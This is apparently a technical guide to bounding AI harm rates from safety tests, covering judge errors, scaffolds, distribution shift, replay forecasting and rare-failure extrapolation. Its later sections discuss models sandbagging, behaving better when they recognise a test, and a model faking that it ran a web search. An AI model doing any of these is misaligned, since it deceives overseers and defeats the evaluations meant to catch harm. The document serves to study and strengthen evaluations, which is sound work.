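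Without a scaffold, 75.9% of the answers counted as safe. Two scaffolds each lowered that rate by 0.8 points, within the two points that Gringras had set beforehand as negligible. One let the model reason in steps with simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the rate by 7.3 points. It splits a question into sub-questions, has the model answer each one separately and then combines the answers.

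The averages hide large changes in opposite directions, so a developer can't use them to tell how a scaffold affects a particular model. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

Gringras then asked whether the 7.3-point drop was really a drop in safety. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce had usually dropped the answer options when it wrote the sub-questions. On 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers without a scaffold, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. GPT-5.2 gave 176, 146 and 158. For Llama 4, restoring the options made no difference. So losing the options seems to explain most of the drop for Opus 4.6, less than half of it for GPT-5.2 and none of it for Llama 4.

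Question format also mattered, even when tasks were not split. On matched sycophancy questions, models resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time when they chose from a list and 53.3% when they wrote their own answer. GPT-5.2 ranked first in one format and Opus 4.6 in the other. However, this comparison varied both the question format and the scoring method, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge scored the written ones.

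An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords. When Gringras replaced the keyword rule with an AI judge, only one of five exploratory findings stayed much the same. DeepSeek had seemed to get 14.2 points worse on borderline requests under a scaffold, but with the AI judge it was 3.6 points better. A developer who counts refusals by keyword should rescore at least a sample by another method.

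Gringras registered the study in advance, planning roughly 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but the main published curve has 18 and the exploratory one has 384. Gringras reports this change openly. The main benefit of registration is that readers can see that the specifications differ from the plan. Map-reduce lowered measured safety in all 18 specifications of the main curve. The scaffold with a critic had a less consistent effect. It slightly lowered safety in the main analysis, but about 74% of the specifications in the exploratory curve showed a statistically significant improvement.

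### Judge, scoring rule and elicitation in ASSERT

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) varied several choices in one audit in *ASSERT*, a Microsoft system for auditing AI models. Its main example measures deception. An AI model plays a user and holds 120 conversations of up to six turns with the tested model, and a judge checks each conversation against ten criteria. 82% of the conversations complied with the rules when GPT-5.5 was both the tested model and the judge and Grok-4.3 played the user.

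Fogliato and colleagues first measured how much this figure varies across repeated runs. When the judge scored the same conversations five more times, the rate stayed between 81% and 83%. When they generated new conversations from the same scenarios, it ranged from 82% to 87%. They treat differences smaller than these as noise.

Several choices moved the rate further. Replacing the simulated user raised it above 90%, as did telling the judge to flag only unambiguous evidence. The choice of judge had the largest effect, as the compliance rates for three systems and three judges show.

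| Judge | Testing GPT-5.5 | Testing Opus-4.7 | Testing Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus-4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge, and Opus-4.7 ranks first under the other two judges. A developer who compares only two judges' overall rates can also miss disagreement about individual conversations. The GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 judges' rates for the GPT-5.5 system differ by only two points, but both judges flagged only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

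Fogliato and colleagues repeated the exercise for three other concepts: how models represent disability, how they respond to people in crisis, and whether they infer sensitive attributes such as a user's health. For crisis response, the elicitation method mattered most. The worst method gave a rate more than 30 points from that of a naturalistic mixture, whereas changing the scoring rule moved the rate by 8 points. For sensitive attributes, no choice of judge, scoring rule or elicitation method moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points, but that stable rate combined very different behaviours, with rates for individual criteria ranging from 0% to 50%.

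Of the 360 conversations in the table, the GPT-5.5 judge flagged 125, the Opus-4.7 judge 68 and the Grok-4.3 judge 11. If all of GPT-5.5's flags were right, Grok-4.3 caught at most 9% of those violations. If Grok-4.3 was right, most of GPT-5.5's flags were false alarms. The developer can't tell from these counts which judge is closer to the truth, and needs to measure the judges' errors to find out.

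### Correct the harm rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss harmful answers, which lowers the detection rate d, and it can flag harmless ones. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that the judge flags, and let h be the true harm rate. The flagged answers consist of the harmful ones that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

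flagged rate = d × h + f × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives the correction:

h = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The formula requires d to be larger than f, because otherwise the judge's flags are no better than guesses. Suppose the judge flags 26 of the 520 answers, or 5%. The table gives the estimated harm rate for different values of d and f.

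| Detection rate | No false alarms | f = 2% | f = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 7.1% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 2.2% |

When harm is rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate, f, can affect the estimated harm rate more than a large change in the detection rate. At f = 5% the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone could account for every flag. Developers may therefore be tempted to explain away bad results by assuming a higher false-alarm rate. To get an upper bound on the harm rate, they should use the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest detection rate that the evidence allows.

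A scoring rule can also compound false alarms. ASSERT fails any conversation that breaks even one criterion. As Fogliato and colleagues point out, if the judge wrongly flags each of k criteria independently with probability α, it wrongly fails the conversation with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k. With ten criteria and a 1% error rate on each, that probability is 9.6%. A longer list of criteria can therefore make a model look worse even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

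In the running example the judge flagged nothing, so there are no false alarms to subtract, and the cautious choice is f = 0. The correction then gives the same tipping point as before. The upper bound is 0.577% / d, so the claim fails when d is below about 58%.

The lack of flags can also help check the judge. If earlier checks had shown that it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, it should have flagged about ten of the 520 even if all were harmless, and the chance of it flagging none would be roughly one in 36,000. The developer should then suspect that the judge wasn't running as it did in those checks, or that these answers are of a different kind from the ones used there.

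Since false alarms only add reading time, the developer can word the judge's instructions strictly and have people read whatever it flags. A clean result from a strict judge is better evidence than one from a lenient judge.

### Measure the detection rate

The most direct way to measure how many harmful answers the judge catches is to plant some. Specialists collect answers they agree are harmful, for example from earlier versions of the model or from a copy without safety training. The developer mixes these with ordinary answers, runs the judge exactly as in the real test, and counts how many of the planted answers it flags. The developer should leave out any answers used to tune the judge's instructions, since the judge would do better on those than on new ones.

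A small set of planted outputs can be enough to show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 58%. The judge has to flag at least 16 of 20, 36 of 50, or 67 of 100. But the developer then relies on two 95% limits, one for the flagged rate and one for the detection rate. Either could be wrong, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence. Using 97.5% limits for both restores 95%. The bound on the flagged rate then rises to 0.71%, so the judge has to catch more than 71% of harmful answers, and it must flag at least 81 of 100 planted outputs to pass. Alternatively, the developer can combine the two uncertainties in a simulation, using probabilistic bias analysis.

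Alternatively, people can label the tested model's own answers, which are more realistic but rarely harmful. If 1% are harmful, reviewers who read all 520 answers would find about five, too few to estimate the judge's detection rate. For a test this small, though, the reviewers could replace the judge, since reading every answer at three minutes each takes 26 hours. The evaluator would still need to estimate how much harm the reviewers miss.

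Checking only the answers that the judge flagged isn't enough, because it shows how many flags are right but not what harm the judge missed.

A judge's detection rate on planted outputs may not carry over to the model's actual harmful answers. People who collect harmful examples tend to pick clear ones, whereas a model with safety training may give help that is partial, technical or surrounded by warnings. Suppose the judge catches 95% of blatant harm and 30% of subtle harm. If 90% of the planted outputs are blatant, the measured detection rate is 88.5%. If 80% of the model's actual harmful answers are subtle, the judge catches only 43% of them, and the upper bound is 1.34%. With these numbers, the claim fails once more than about 57% of the harmful answers are subtle. Safety training could raise the subtle share above that level by removing the blatant answers first, so a judge's detection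 rate may fall as the model improves.

Some evidence suggests that judges are this fragile. Zhang cites two studies. In one, by Eiras and colleagues, small changes in the style of an answer raised a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. In the other, by Schwinn and colleagues, judges did little better than chance on answers from adversarial attacks. The developer should therefore measure the detection rate separately for each kind of harm, include planted outputs in the tested model's own style, and check the claim against the lowest rate as well as the average.

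### Assumptions that every specification shares

Map-reduce lowered measured safety in all 18 specifications of Gringras's main curve. But every specification included the bias and truthfulness questions, whose answer options map-reduce had dropped. The specifications varied in which benchmarks and models they included and how they treated unreadable answers, and no combination of these choices could have revealed the missing options. Gringras found the problem by inspecting what the scaffold sent to the model, and then ran a new experiment.

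Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If two judges each miss 30% of harmful answers, 9% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 30% do when they miss the same answers. In the second case, their agreement makes the result look more secure than it is. Fogliato and colleagues warn that errors may be correlated across a whole audit when AI models write the scenarios, play the user and judge the answers. A developer can measure the overlap in judges' mistakes directly by planting harmful outputs and counting how many no judge flags.

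To find the assumptions that a multiverse leaves untested, the developer can ask, for each row of the register, which specifications would have given a different result if the assumption were false. For the row on the judge, several of the 48 might have, since they use different judge models and wordings. But all 48 use the same prompts and the same definition of harm, and a model that recognises the test could behave well in all six sets of answers. Even if all 48 gave clean results, the rows on independence, the definition of harm, real use and behaviour outside the test would still be untested.

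## Test the assumption that the test resembles real use

The 520 prompts can differ from real use in two ways. Users may send the tested kinds of request in different proportions, or they may send kinds that the test doesn't contain. The developer should treat these problems separately, because a single number can be used to bound the effect of different proportions, but no result on the 520 prompts can bound what happens on requests unlike any of them.

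### The weight ratio

Suppose that the test contains every kind of request that users send, and that each kind draws harmful answers as often in use as on the test. Let tᵢ be kind i's share of the test, sᵢ its share of real use, and hᵢ its harm rate. Then

rate on the test = sum of tᵢhᵢ

rate in use = sum of sᵢhᵢ = sum of (sᵢ/tᵢ) × tᵢhᵢ

The weight ratio W is the largest of the ratios sᵢ/tᵢ, the most that any kind of request is over-represented in use compared with the test. Replacing every ratio with W can't make the sum smaller, so

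rate in use ≤ W × rate on the test

If the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.577% on the test, the bound for real use reaches 1% at W = 1.73. The register gives the same limit for the ratio of the harm rate in use to the harm rate on the test, but nobody knows the harm rate in use before release. W depends only on how common each kind of request is, so the developer can estimate it by counting requests from an earlier version's users, without scoring any answers.

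The rate in use equals W times the test rate only if all the harm comes from the most over-represented kinds. So if W is 2, the test no longer supports the claim, but the claim may still be true.

Suppose coding requests make up 10% of the test, or 52 prompts, but 25% of use. W is then 2.5, and the upper bound rises to 1.44%. Giving the coding answers more weight doesn't fix this, because they all score zero, so the test needs more coding prompts. If nᵢ is the number of prompts of kind i, W × 3/n is the largest value of 3sᵢ/nᵢ. To claim a bound of 1%, the developer therefore needs at least 300 times sᵢ prompts of each kind, where sᵢ is that kind's share of use. For coding that is 75, so 23 more clean answers would restore the claim.

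The kinds of request also have to be narrow enough that each has the same harm rate in the test and in real use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the tested model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Matching the topics isn't enough if users favour a wording that the test writers didn't think of.

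Some differences, such as language, topic and length, are easier to measure than others, such as what the user intends. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) recommends correcting for the measured differences first and putting a limit only on the rest. For example, some online surveys overestimated how many people had been vaccinated. They under-represented people without a college education by at least 20 percentage points, which analysts can correct for. They may also have missed people who distrust health authorities, but analysts can only guess by how much. If the developer matches the 520 prompts to real use on every measured trait, the whole margin of 1.73 is available for unmeasured differences.

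The limit W can also be interpreted as a minimum subset size. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) calculates how a model performs on the worst subset that makes up at least a share α of the data. W equals 1/α, so a W of 1.73 corresponds to a subset of about 58% of the test. The paper also suggests finding the smallest α at which performance is still acceptable, which is a tipping point. Its estimate can't be used directly on a clean test, because every subset scores zero, so the developer should apply W to the upper bound.

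Small changes in proportions can overturn a conclusion about an average. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider a treatment whose effect varies widely between patients. The average effect is slightly beneficial, at −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. Among the 90% of patients who benefit least, the average effect is harmful. Leaving out the 5% who benefit most would reverse the result, which corresponds to a W of only 1.05.

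### How medical researchers apply a trial to other patients

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they apply the result of a trial to people who weren't in it. Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator*, started from a trial that helped people in drug and alcohol treatment programmes to stop smoking. They wanted to know how well the method would work for all smokers in the US who seek such treatment. The effect depended on how addicted people were to cigarettes at the start, which the trial had recorded but the national survey of the target population had not. In the simplest version of their model, the error from ignoring such a trait is

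error = change in the effect per unit of the trait × difference in the trait's average between the trial and the target population

If either factor is zero, the trial result carries over unchanged. Otherwise, the researchers try a range of plausible values for the unknown average. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) reports that a new treatment's estimated advantage stayed between about 36 and 39 immune cells per unit of blood as the assumed share of target patients with one characteristic rose from 20% to 60%, so the conclusion hardly depends on that unknown share.

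The developer can use the same formula for harm rates. Suppose that 5% of the test prompts and 25% of real requests are in languages other than English. W is 5, which gives an upper bound of 2.9%, and the claim fails. But this bound allows for the possibility that all the harm comes from the other languages. The trial formula gives

rate in use = rate on the test + 0.20 × (harm rate in other languages − harm rate in English)

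The claim now holds if the difference between the two harm rates is below 2.1 percentage points. If tests of earlier versions show a difference of about 0.5 percentage points, the developer can defend the claim even though W is 5.

Statisticians judge whether an unrecorded trait could plausibly reach the tipping point by checking how close the recorded traits come to it. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) recommends checking both how strongly a trait changes the effect and how unevenly it is distributed between the trial and the target population. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (Huang, 2022) proposes a similar comparison and applies it to job training experiments. In the running example, if no recorded trait has a ratio above 1.3, an unrecorded trait would have to be more unevenly distributed than any of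 them to overturn the claim. This is reassuring only if the developer has recorded the traits that matter.

### Requests that the test never reached

A kind of request that is missing from the test has a share of zero there, so W is infinite and the bound is useless. The developer needs a different calculation. Let u be the share of use that consists of untested kinds:

rate in use = (1 − u) × tested rate + u × untested rate

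If 5% of use is untested, the tested part contributes at most 0.95 × 0.577%, or 0.55%, to the overall harm rate. That leaves 0.45 percentage points for the untested 5%, so the claim fails if the harm rate there exceeds about 9%.

| Share of use untested | Harm rate there that overturns the claim |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | None |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 22% |
| 5% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 2.7% |

Testing more prompts of the same kinds would hardly help. Even if the developer knew that the harm rate for those kinds was exactly zero, a harm rate of 20% in the untested 5% would reach the limit.

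As Kaur points out, a clean test puts no limit on the untested rate. The chance of a clean test is (1 − tested rate)^520, which is the same whether the model answers all of the untested requests harmfully or none of them. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem when the target population includes patients outside the range the trial covered. Researchers then have to judge whether extrapolating is reasonable.

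The developer can measure the share u, though not the harm rate within it. Staff can sort a random sample of real requests into tested and untested kinds. If they find no untested kinds among 710 requests, the rule of three puts u below 0.43%, and the claim would still hold even if every answer in that share were harmful. This estimate covers only past use, and a new tool or a new group of customers can raise u suddenly.

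All 520 prompts in the running example try to draw out harmful answers, and most real requests don't, so strictly speaking u is close to 100%. Developers usually assume that ordinary requests draw harmful answers less often than prompts written to elicit them. This assumption is reasonable for instructions on making weapons, but much less so for harms that arise in everyday work, such as a model claiming to have checked something when it hasn't. The developer can leave ordinary requests out of u only for harms where the assumption is defensible.

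Readers of a published benchmark often can't estimate u because they don't know what the test covered. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks their designers had defined in advance. Only 34% stated which risks they covered.

### People who search for failures

Both calculations average over all use, but an attacker isn't an average user. Suppose one in a million ordinary requests is a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards. Someone who discovers that prompt can send it every time, so W is a million for that person.

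Even an unskilled attacker can get a harmful answer from a model that passes the test. If the harm rate is 0.577%, which the test can't rule out, someone who tries unrelated prompts of the tested kinds has a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer within 120 attempts and a 90% chance within 400. An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts.

Repeating the same request can also draw a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 varied answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

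A claim about attackers therefore needs evidence from people who search at least as hard as attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators lose most of their advantage if someone publishes or steals the model's weights (the numbers that define it), because attackers can then use the same methods. The 520 fixed prompts aren't such a search, so the developer should say that the 1% claim doesn't cover determined attackers.

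### Tests built from real conversations

For ordinary use, developers can bring W close to 1 by testing on requests that users have already sent. An easier version keeps an existing benchmark and weights its results by how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues do this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of benchmark requests for hateful content and 2.2% of those about self-harm, a ratio of about two. Requests for hateful content are also more common in WildChat, so weighting raises the ratio to about six. The method assumes that the benchmark's requests are as hard to refuse as those of real users, and that every answer other than a refusal is harmful.

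OpenAI tried a more direct method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. An AI judge counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers. After release, the researchers applied the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compared the rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

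Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The table compares some of the results for GPT-5.4 with those from a curated test of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave.

| Type of content | Unsafe answers on the curated test | Forecast per 100,000 answers | Actual rate per 100,000 answers |
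|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The curated test makes violence look like a bigger problem than sexual content, but sexual content was eight times as common in real use. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both scored 0.0% on extremism in the curated test, although the actual rate rose more than fivefold between them. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the curated test in 7.

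With recent conversations, forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, in one direction or the other, so a typical underestimate would exceed the running example's margin of 1.73. For GPT-5.4, the actual rate was more than twice the forecast in 5 of the 20 categories. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

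Williams and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the error came from changes in what users send. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own users and from users of GPT-5.2, and the two rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The bigger errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can fix more easily than they can predict what users will send. But a factor of 2.5 in the wrong direction would still overturn the 1% claim.

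With a larger replay, the conclusion can tolerate larger errors of this kind. If the developer replayed 3,000 conversations and the judge flagged nothing, the margin would be 10, so the conclusion would hold despite a fivefold error but not a 21-fold one.

The evidence for the method is also mixed in other ways. The researchers had registered a prediction that it would beat simply assuming each rate stays the same as the previous model's. On average it didn't, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half. They also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the outcomes. A comparison with the curated test favoured replay, but they don't count it as confirmation because they had corrected an error after seeing the results.

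Replay also leaves some use untested. The main study excluded business customers, software that calls the model directly, the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files. It can't show how people will use features that don't exist yet. Replay is also likely to miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't turn up in a million. The researchers calculated that their audit of about 700,000 conversations could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that occur more often than roughly once in 35,000 conversations, assuming the audit would detect anything that happened ten times.

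Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites. An unreleased model can't safely repeat those actions on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. An AI judge was shown a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to online services, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

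Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat instead, the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. Product statistics can't replace conversation data. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks and retention show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether a safety claim is true.

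### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see on the test

A service that answers millions of requests will produce failures too rare for any replay to catch. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such failures from small samples. They estimate the probability that each prompt draws a harmful answer, rather than recording whether a single answer was harmful. This provides information even when every answer on the test was harmless. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of prompts.

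The extrapolation relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If p is the chance that the worst prompt in a sample draws a harmful answer, −ln p tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.1% chance of drawing a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a drop of a third. If the pattern continues, it falls to 3.1 for 10,000 prompts and 2.0 for 100,000, which correspond to chances of about 5% and 13%.

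Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts like these are accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but far too rough for a margin of 1.73. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes far more computing.

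Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples because they sampled from a version of the model that they had altered to misbehave more often, then corrected mathematically for the alteration. This method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. They could predict the worst risk in 70% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests by using the other 30%. This was a fairly easy test because all the requests were rewordings of the same 309 originals and the split was random, so most originals had versions in both parts.

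Both methods assume that the test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study what happens when the distribution changes, and that real attackers may adapt to the model. More precise estimates don't remove this assumption. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion on small models, but only for a fixed prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often twelve models produce extremely long answers to artificially generated prompts. The probabilities varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues warn readers not to treat them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A developer who adopts one of these methods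 still needs W and u to convert the test result into a rate in real use.

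## Test the assumption that the model showed its real ability and behaviour

Even a test built from real conversations measures only what the model did on that test. Weak elicitation, sandbagging and evaluation awareness can all make the model look safer than it is, but a developer can quantify each one and find its tipping point, the size at which it would change the safety conclusion.

### How much ability the failures could hide

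As an illustration, a developer gives a model 100 tasks that stand in for dangerous work, such as exploiting security flaws, and it solves 20. The developer claims that the model's true ability is below 50%. Let s be the share of the 80 failures that the model could have avoided, whether it failed deliberately or because evaluators gave it poor tools or instructions. Then

true ability = 20% + s × 80%

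If s = 0, the score is accurate. The claim fails once s reaches 30/80, or 37.5%. Without any assumption about s, true ability could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and more tasks of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. Sampling error lowers the tipping point to about 31%, because a model that solves 20 of 100 tasks could have a long-run success rate of up to about 28%.

Past results show that s can be much larger than this. Better software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2 from 5% to 71%, so weak elicitation had caused at least 69% of the original failures.

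Weak elicitation and sandbagging can both make a model fail tasks it is able to do, so their effects should be counted together. If experience with earlier models suggests that better tools would turn a quarter of the failures into successes, the claim holds only if the model deliberately failed at most another 12.5% of the failed tasks.

When a model fails a task, we don't know whether it could have solved it. This is like a missing result in a clinical trial, where the reason the result is missing is closely related to the result itself, because a model can deliberately fail only the tasks it is able to solve. Treating every failure as inability replaces each missing result with the value most favourable to the developer.

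### Narrow the range

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples, can bring out ability that prompts don't. The developer trains a copy on worked solutions to some of the tasks and tests it on others. If the copy solves 35% instead of 20%, the training has recovered 15 percentage points. It may not have recovered everything, so let e be the share of hidden ability that it brings out:

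true ability = 20% + 15% / e

The claim fails if e is below 50%. To estimate e, the developer can train another copy of the model to hide a skill it is known to have, then apply the same fine-tuning. If this brings back 40 of 50 hidden successes, e is about 80%, with a lower 95% limit of about 68%. True ability is then about 39%, or 42% at the lower limit, and the claim holds. This assumes that a skill the developer trained the model to hide comes back as easily as one the model hides by itself. Fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, which makes the estimate of true ability too high. For a safety claim, overestimating ability is less dangerous than underestimating it, and the higher estimate may be correct if attackers could do the same training.

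The developer can also ask several teams to elicit the model in different ways and count every task that at least one team gets it to solve. If the total is 31, the lower limit rises from 20% to 31%, and the claim now fails if the model could have solved 27.5% of the remaining 69 tasks. As with multiple judges, this is reassuring only if the teams tend to miss different tasks. Five methods that each have a 30% chance of revealing a hidden success together miss 17% of them if their failures are independent, but 70% if they all fail on the same tasks. If each method also wrongly credits the model with 2% of the tasks it can't do, five independent methods together credit it with nearly 10% of those tasks.

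Some statistical tests can detect signs of sandbagging from scores alone. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that can't answer any of them should get about 25 right by guessing. It would get 17 or fewer less than 4% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the model can identify some of the right answers and is avoiding them. A model that picks the right option only 10% of the time would score 17 or fewer in 99% of tests, but one that picks it 20% of the time would do so in only 27%, so a higher score doesn't show that the model was trying. The test also assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge guesses evenly among the options, which may be false if the wrong ones are unusually plausible.

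Another test pairs each dangerous task with a harmless one of the same difficulty. If the model solves 45 of the 100 harmless tasks and only 20 of the dangerous ones, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The harmless score then suggests a true ability of about 45%, with an upper bound of about 54%, and the claim no longer holds. This reasoning assumes that the paired tasks are equally hard and that the model performs at its full ability on the harmless ones. The test can also miss small gaps. With 100 tasks of each kind and a 5% false-alarm rate, it would miss a true gap between 30% and 20% about half the time.

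### Count only the prompts the model did not recognise

According to the register, the test of 520 prompts sets no limit if the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. That is true if the model recognises every prompt as a test, but any prompts it fails to recognise still provide evidence.

In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the 520 prompts, only the other 104 could have drawn a harmful answer, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/104, or 2.9%, on the rate of harmful answers. The claim requires 300 unrecognised prompts, so it fails once the model recognises more than 220, which puts the tipping point at 42%.

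Recognition may also make a model more careful without making it perfect. Let a be the share of prompts that the model recognises, and let g be its harm rate on recognised prompts divided by its harm rate on the others. The bound for unrecognised prompts is then

0.577% / [1 − a(1 − g)]

| Share recognised (a) | g = 0: never harmful when it recognises a test | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
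| 20% | 0.72% | 0.68% | 0.64% |
| 42% | 0.99% | 0.84% | 0.73% |
| 80% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 0.96% |
| 95% | 11.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

If recognition only halves the harm rate, the claim holds until the model recognises about 85% of the prompts. So the developer needs to know both how often the model recognises a test and how much that changes its behaviour. If recognising a test makes the model behave worse, g is above 1 and the test overestimates the harm rate in use.

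A model can also mistake real requests for tests. If it is never harmful when it takes a request for a test, the harm rate in use divided by the rate on the test is (1 − share of real requests it takes for tests) / (1 − a). With a at 80%, this ratio is 5 if the model never makes that mistake. If it takes 70% of real requests for tests, the ratio is only 1.5 and the claim would hold. A developer shouldn't count on such mistakes, since a later version may stop making them.

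The calculation treats the 104 unrecognised prompts as a fair sample of all 520, and they may not be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview's unstated suspicion that it was being tested rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information. If the most dangerous prompts are also the easiest to recognise as tests, the 104 are mostly mild and the true bound is higher than 2.9%.

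### What measurements of awareness pick up

The simplest way to estimate a is to count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe simulated cybersecurity exercises run by AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would misbehave) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time.

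For the 520 prompts, a recognition rate of 2% would put the bound at 0.59%, and a rate of 45% would put it at 1.05%, so whether the claim holds would depend solely on how recognition is measured. Neither recognition rate is clearly the right one, because a model can notice a test without writing that down, and asking a model about the purpose of an exercise can give it an idea it didn't have while working.

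A count of written remarks misses any awareness of being tested that a model doesn't put into words, but researchers can look for it with interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it.

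Later models score higher on a stricter measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an AI judge scored internal readings from automated audits. The judge found a link between awareness of a test and a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. If all of those choices had been to behave better, and the same share applied to the 520 prompts, 43% would be just past the tipping point. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. In the terms used here, Anthropic published an estimate of a but not of g.

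Asking a model to tell tests from real use, as *EvalDetectBench* did, may overstate what it notices while working. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four models as research assistants inside an AI company, using 297 scenarios. None of the models sabotaged the research unprompted, but all of them could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data when asked. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, seeing no sabotage puts an upper bound of about 1% on each model's sabotage rate. If a model had recognised four in five of the scenarios and behaved well because of it, only the remaining fifth would count as evidence, and the bound would rise to about 5%.

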